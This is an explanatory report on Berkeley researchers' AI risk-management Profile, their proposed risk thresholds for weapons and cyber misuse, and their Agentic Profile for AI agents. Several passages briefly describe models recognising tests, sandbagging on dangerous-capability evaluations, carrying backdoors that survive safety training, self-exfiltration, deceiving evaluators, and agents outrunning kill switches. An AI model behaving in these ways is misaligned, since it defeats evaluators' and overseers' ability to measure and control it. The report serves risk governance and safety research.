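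The testers also suspect that the model recognises some of the tests. They have no reliable way to measure this, so Tarn enters it in the risk register and sets a date to review it. As a control, Tarn plans to offer the model through its own servers first. It reports the retraining result in the model card but shows the six answers only to an auditor.

Finally, Tarn has to make a go/no-go decision. If it accepts that its model is near the open-weights frontier, it shouldn't publish the weights next month, because the closed release comes first. The Berkeley Profile gives much less guidance on what to do afterwards. It doesn't specify whether the closed release should last three months or twelve, and Tarn still has to decide whether the six answers amount to substantial help. One board might keep the weights private permanently and another might publish them after a summer without incidents,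 and both could plausibly say they had followed all nine steps.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

Version 1.1, from January 2025, was the first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. The nine steps stayed nearly the same. The researchers changed most mentions of general-purpose "systems" to "models" to show that they were mainly addressing the companies that train the underlying models. They also added material from NIST's Generative AI Profile and more resources on red-teaming, documentation, auditing training data and protecting model weights.

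They expanded the sections on manipulation, job losses, situational awareness and "sandbagging", in which a model does worse than it could in a test of dangerous abilities. They also warned that developers may be unable to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Researchers at Anthropic had built backdoors into language models and then failed to remove them with standard safety training. A developer that finds a backdoor may therefore have to withdraw the model instead of repairing it.

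Version 1.1 appears to be the latest as of late 2026, although the researchers had planned to update the Profile every year. Madkour also submitted it as a preprint in June 2025, under the title *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI*.

The Berkeley Profile is becoming dated. Its examples of frontier models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from August 2024. The researchers wrote that they didn't yet know enough about AI agents to offer much practical advice. They have since covered agents in the separate Agentic Profile.

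### The test on released models

Before publishing version 1.0, Barrett and colleagues applied their draft guidance to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which were already on the market. They rated how far each model's developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they couldn't find enough information. For version 1.1 they published a separate test on newer models.

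The researchers used only public information for the 2023 test, so a developer that had done careful work but published little could get a poor rating. They also noted that they applied the guidance from outside and after the fact, whereas a developer would use it while building a model. The test can illustrate what the steps mean for a real model. To find out whether the steps make models safer, somebody would have to compare developers that follow them with those that don't.

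### Should it be compulsory?

Nobody enforces the Profile. In December 2023, Barrett and colleagues argued that voluntary guidance was not enough. They wanted governments to develop the standards further, including criteria for unacceptable risk, and to make them mandatory for developers of general-purpose models. They also wanted governments to give regulators the power and money to enforce the standards. In the October talk, Barrett had called for penalties and for sufficient testing before release, including for models with downloadable weights.

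They mainly argued that companies were all choosing their own safeguards, and that a voluntary commitment depends on the support of whoever is in charge. They cited the recent upheaval in OpenAI's leadership as a sign of how fragile such commitments are. They also named two bills then before Congress, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act and the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, as examples of a standards-based approach.

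Competition is another reason for a legal duty. A company that delays a release for months of testing can lose customers to a less careful one. The researchers hope that widespread norms will let developers compete without cutting back on safety, but this works only if most competitors follow the norms, whereas a law would bind all of them.

However, the Profile would make a poor law as it stands. An inspector could check whether a company has written down a risk limit or hired outside testers, but would struggle to prove that a closed release was too short when the text asks only for a "sufficient" time. The Profile also acknowledges that best practice for these models is at an early stage and will change substantially, and it calls for further work on the standards. If lawmakers had copied the 2023 text into a statute, companies might now be following outdated instructions.

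### Have developers used it?

It is difficult to tell from a company's behaviour whether it has used the Profile, because many of the Profile's ideas came from companies. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, for example, came four years before version 1.0. A developer's own document that cites the Profile or goes through its steps would be better evidence.

Comments on the drafts show that some developers were interested, but not that they changed their procedures. The researchers also promoted the Profile to governments. *Executive Order on Generative AI* (Nonnecke, 2023) recommended the draft to California's state government, which was preparing a report on the uses and risks of generative AI. Nonnecke helped write the Profile, so this recommendation isn't evidence of adoption either.

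Two years after version 1.0, developers were still far from doing what the researchers wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), which covers evidence up to early November 2025, found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. The institute is not a neutral judge, since it is a campaigning group that has funded the Hub. It was grading companies, so its results can't show whether the Profile is good advice, but they support the researchers' view that voluntary guidance is not enough.

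## How does the group propose to set risk limits and govern AI agents?

The Berkeley researchers want developers to set risk limits in advance, well short of severe harm, and to let people outside the company help decide what those limits should be. They give provisional figures for limits on help with weapons, but describe most of their other limits only in words. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, they recommend increasing oversight as agents become able to do more on their own.

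### The promise made in Seoul

At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk from their models would be intolerable unless reduced, but they didn't specify that point. The Berkeley Profile also tells developers to set a limit without specifying one. Raman, Madkour, Murphy, Jackson and Newman wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* to help companies and governments choose limits.

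They define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality or economic loss, or of an unwelcome change in a society's values and norms. The harm can come from deliberate misuse, from a fault, or from a chain of smaller failures. They chose eight categories and proposed at least one limit for each:

| Category | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning or carrying out an attack |
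| Cyberattacks | It can help to create novel or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Model autonomy | It can copy itself or move itself off its developer's computers |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Its false statements cause immediate severe harm, which could get worse as they spread |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators |
| Toxicity | It produces illegal toxic content on request |
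| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace so many jobs, without adequate support, that large groups have no means to live |

### Compute, capability and risk

The easiest limit to check is a compute threshold, a limit on the calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, treats general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their training took more than 10^25 operations. A company knows early how much calculation its model's training takes, but better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less.

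A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as helping a novice plan an attack. Companies can test for such abilities, but the same ability is more dangerous in some settings than in others. A risk threshold combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers have little accident data from which to calculate such a figure.

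The Berkeley researchers recommend using several measures together because each kind of threshold has a weakness. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds and for erring on the side of safety when data are scarce.

### Where the limits should go

Much of the researchers' advice aims to leave a margin of safety, because tests may miss some of a model's abilities and users can often get round its safeguards. They therefore set the limit at a "substantial" increase in danger, before it becomes "severe". If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, they suggest a limit about halfway to the level of a human expert. They also recommend that some limits apply to what the model could do without safeguards.

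To recognise a substantial increase, a developer needs a base case, meaning what people could do without the model. For weapons and cyberattacks, this is usually what they could find on the internet. The researchers warn against relying on comparisons with earlier models. Suppose the limit is a gain of 25 points on a test. The first model scores 10 points above people who have only the internet, and each new model adds another 10. No model crosses the limit when the developer compares it with its predecessor, but the third is 30 points above the base case.

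A large study can detect a very small effect, and the researchers don't want to punish developers for measuring carefully. A minimal increase should therefore lead to more testing and better safeguards, but needn't stop the model. Sometimes a study's results are too imprecise to show whether an increase is minimal or substantial. If the limit is 25 points and a study finds a gain of 18, with a plausible range from 8 to 28, the true gain could be above or below the limit. The developer should then repeat the study with more participants.

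The developer also estimates how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be, for instance on a scale whose first two levels are 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. A company that counts only deaths may accept risks that it would reject if it considered quality of life. Where numbers are unreliable, the researchers add qualitative assessments, such as the effect on fundamental rights.

The researchers also want regulators, rather than developers alone, to set tolerable levels of harm with help from outside experts and affected communities. Developers would have to show that their models stay below those levels. The researchers cite a survey of AI experts in which 51 to 78 percent agreed that third parties should set such limits.

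### A limit for help with weapons

When the researchers wrote the case study on weapons, the evidence was mixed. AI models matched or beat experts with doctorates on some biology and chemistry tests, but they gave only limited help with carrying out an attack. In an earlier experiment, scientists modified a specialised drug-discovery model, which then generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Turning a computer design into a weapon would take much more work, but the result is a good reason to test how general-purpose models work together with specialised tools.

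To measure how much a model helps, the researchers recommend a human uplift study. One group of participants plans a fictitious attack with the internet alone, and another has both the internet and the model. Experts grade the plans, and the difference between the groups is an estimate of the model's contribution. The researchers would call the risk intolerable if, at any stage of an attack, the model does one of the following:

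- raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of the plan by at least 25 points out of 100
- takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert level, if that is a gain of at least 10 points

Suppose non-experts score 20 without the model and 40 with it, while experts score 60. The 20-point gain is too small to cross the second limit, but it closes half the gap between non-experts and experts, so the model crosses the third. A developer that didn't compare its participants with experts would miss this.

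The first limit seems too lenient. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1 percent to 20 percent would make success 20 times as likely, but the 19-point increase would still be acceptable under that limit. The researchers call their figures provisional. The 25-point figure matches a warning level that Anthropic was using for the accuracy of attack plans. The researchers did not derive it from the number of attacks or deaths that a society might accept.

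### Should the limits rest on estimated risk?

Koessler and colleagues propose something closer to starting from acceptable harm. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps how a model could lead to harm, and finally works out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. The company can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so it doesn't accidentally tolerate far more danger from one than from the other. Setting the limit first also makes it harder for the company to decide, once it has a finished model, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

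The Berkeley researchers reply that estimates for rare disasters depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very wide range. They cite an estimate that laboratory accidents could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. If society's limit were once in 1,000 years, the risk could be above or below it. When the researchers illustrate how to add likelihoods to their own limits, they use the placeholders "x%" and "y%" instead of figures.

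The disagreement with Koessler and colleagues is smaller than the Berkeley paper suggests, and is more about emphasis than about what developers should do now. The paper presents them as wanting to define thresholds primarily by risk, but they accept that risk estimates are still unreliable. For now, they advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and to use risk thresholds to help set them. They also warn that a company could produce artificially low risk estimates to stay under a limit.

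Another objection is that limits built around future catastrophes distract from harm AI is already causing. The Berkeley researchers largely agree. Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After workshop feedback, they added harms that build up slowly, such as discrimination and job losses, and wrote a case study on misinformation.

They also propose different remedies for these harms. A wrong answer about house plants matters less than one about medicine, so regulators could keep an unreliable model out of healthcare without stopping its development. This is sensible, but the new limits are harder to apply. A developer can check before release whether a model produces illegal content, but not whether it will leave large groups of people without a livelihood, because that also depends on employers and governments.

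### Cheap tests first, experts second

Capability thresholds are only useful if developers can afford to test their models often. In *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (2024), Barrett and colleagues proposed testing in two stages, an approach the threshold paper also recommends. The developer first runs an open benchmark, a public set of standard questions and answers, which is quick and cheap but not very accurate. If the score suggests a high potential for misuse, experts carry out closed red-teaming, which can use details that would be unsafe to publish.

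A company with 20 versions of a model could run the benchmark on all of them and pay experts to red-team the two that score highest. The experts would never see a dangerous model that does badly on the benchmark, perhaps because the questions test knowledge and the model's strength is planning. The company can reduce this problem by setting a low threshold for expert review, but then it has to pay for more red-teaming.

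### Later work on cyberattacks

The group returned to thresholds in January 2026 with *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, in which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found many of the limits published by companies vague. Companies referred to "meaningful" or "significant" help without defining it, and often didn't specify whether the attacker was a novice or an expert. A few used numbers, such as the AI company Magic, which set one of its limits at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks.

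The researchers also thought companies paid too much attention to spectacular new attacks. They described a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. A limit on novel attacks could miss such a case because the main change was how little skill the attacker needed.

They propose modelling the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a probability that depends on the ones leading to it. Take an invented example with two variables, the quality of AI-written phishing emails and whether an attack succeeds. There is a 30 percent chance that the model writes at expert level. Attacks succeed 20 percent of the time with expert emails and 5 percent of the time otherwise. The overall chance of success is:

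0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095, or 9.5 percent

If new tests raise the chance that the email is of expert quality to 80 percent, the probability that an attack succeeds rises to 17 percent. The network can also be used to reason backwards from an outcome. With the original figures, if an attack has succeeded, the probability that the email was of expert quality is 0.06 / 0.095, or about 63 percent. A real network would have many more variables, and the researchers would fill it with test results, data on past attacks and expert opinion.

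The network produces an estimate of risk, which brings the group closer to Koessler and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues admit that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that experts disagree, and that somebody has to keep the network up to date. They don't propose a definitive threshold either. They regard how much risk is intolerable as a question for society, which even a precise estimate can't answer.

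*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that company limits still differed in July 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold, OpenAI's limits described what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's referred to expected harm. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues suggest a common minimum based on expected harm, calculated by multiplying three factors: the number of attacks per year, the chance of success, and the harm per success. The Berkeley limit on an attacker's chance of success covers only the second factor. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the public evidence too thin to support any number, which is a reason to treat the Berkeley figures with caution.

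### Why agents need separate guidance

Madkour, Newman and colleagues published the Agentic Profile in February 2026. Like the Berkeley Profile, it builds on the AI RMF. Announcing the launch, Bay Area Science wrote that agents share many risks with other advanced AI systems, but that their ability to work independently adds new ones.

Most existing guidance is about the model, but an agent also has tools, a memory and access to other systems, and may pass work to other agents. A safe model can therefore still be part of a dangerous system. Suppose a company has one agent that reads suppliers' price lists and another that places orders. If the first misreads a price, the second may order ten times too much. Testing each agent separately might not reveal the problem, because the second responded correctly to the number it received. The Profile recommends testing agents together, and under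 difficult conditions such as partial system failures and tight deadlines.

The Profile sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. The levels range from L0, where the agent has no autonomy and a person controls it directly, to L5, where it has full autonomy and the user only observes. Oversight should increase with the level, and agents at L4 and L5 need extra measures such as detailed activity logs and strict permission management. Companies have to assign the levels carefully, since an agent that can only draft a payment needs much less oversight than one that can send it.

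The categories of risk include:

- discrimination and toxic content, which feedback between agents can amplify
- loss of privacy and security, for example when an agent's memory holds personal data
- misinformation that one agent produces and others reuse
- misuse by criminals or other attackers, who could automate several stages of an attack
- problems between people and agents, such as users who trust an agent too much
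- loss of control

### Who is responsible for an agent?

Several companies may have a part in one agent, which makes it hard to say who should prevent a failure. The Profile gives each of them different duties. If a manufacturer buys an agent to pay its suppliers, the work might be divided like this:

- The developer of the underlying model makes sure that it plans and uses tools safely.
- The vendor that sells the agent assesses its security and tells the manufacturer which parts of the payment process are risky.
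- The manufacturer, as the buyer, assesses the risks in its own business, requires the vendor to disclose the agent's level of autonomy, and puts safeguards for agents in the contract.
- The employee who uses the agent gives it clear instructions and reads each request for approval before agreeing to it.

The last duty is probably the weakest protection. An employee who has to approve 300 payments a day will soon stop reading them. The Profile acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can review, and recommends automated monitoring for routine actions and human review for unusual or high-stakes ones.

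It also recommends automatic and manual ways to shut an agent down, strict limits on what the agent can access, and an investigation before anyone restarts it. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticizes such controls mainly for assuming that an agent works in separate steps that people can review, when it may carry out a whole plan without pausing.

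The Berkeley researchers acknowledge several limits to their approach. Experts don't agree on how to classify agents, and many methods for measuring the risks are immature, especially for behaviour that appears only when agents interact. Managing agents takes more money and expertise than managing general-purpose models, and competition may tempt companies to spend less on it. Some safeguards also have drawbacks for users. Detailed logs, for example, help investigators find out what went wrong but can become a form of constant surveillance. The researchers suggest recording only what is necessary, encrypting it and setting a date to delete it.

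### Who has used the Agentic Profile?

Within months, a Stanford Law School article criticized the Profile but called it the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents. The article promotes a competing catalogue of 48 controls, so its author had little reason to flatter the Berkeley group.

Two companies that sell services in this field have also drawn on it. The compliance company Speeki cites it in *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, a guide to the Map function of the AI RMF. Openlayer's *Agentic AI Risk* (2026) recommends it as a starting point for companies assessing agents, alongside guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency.

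*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists the Profile among its references. The paper presents a way to assess how companies that deploy agents affect society's ability to cope with failures, and tries it on Microsoft's public documents. There is no clear public example yet of a company that builds or runs its agents according to the Profile.
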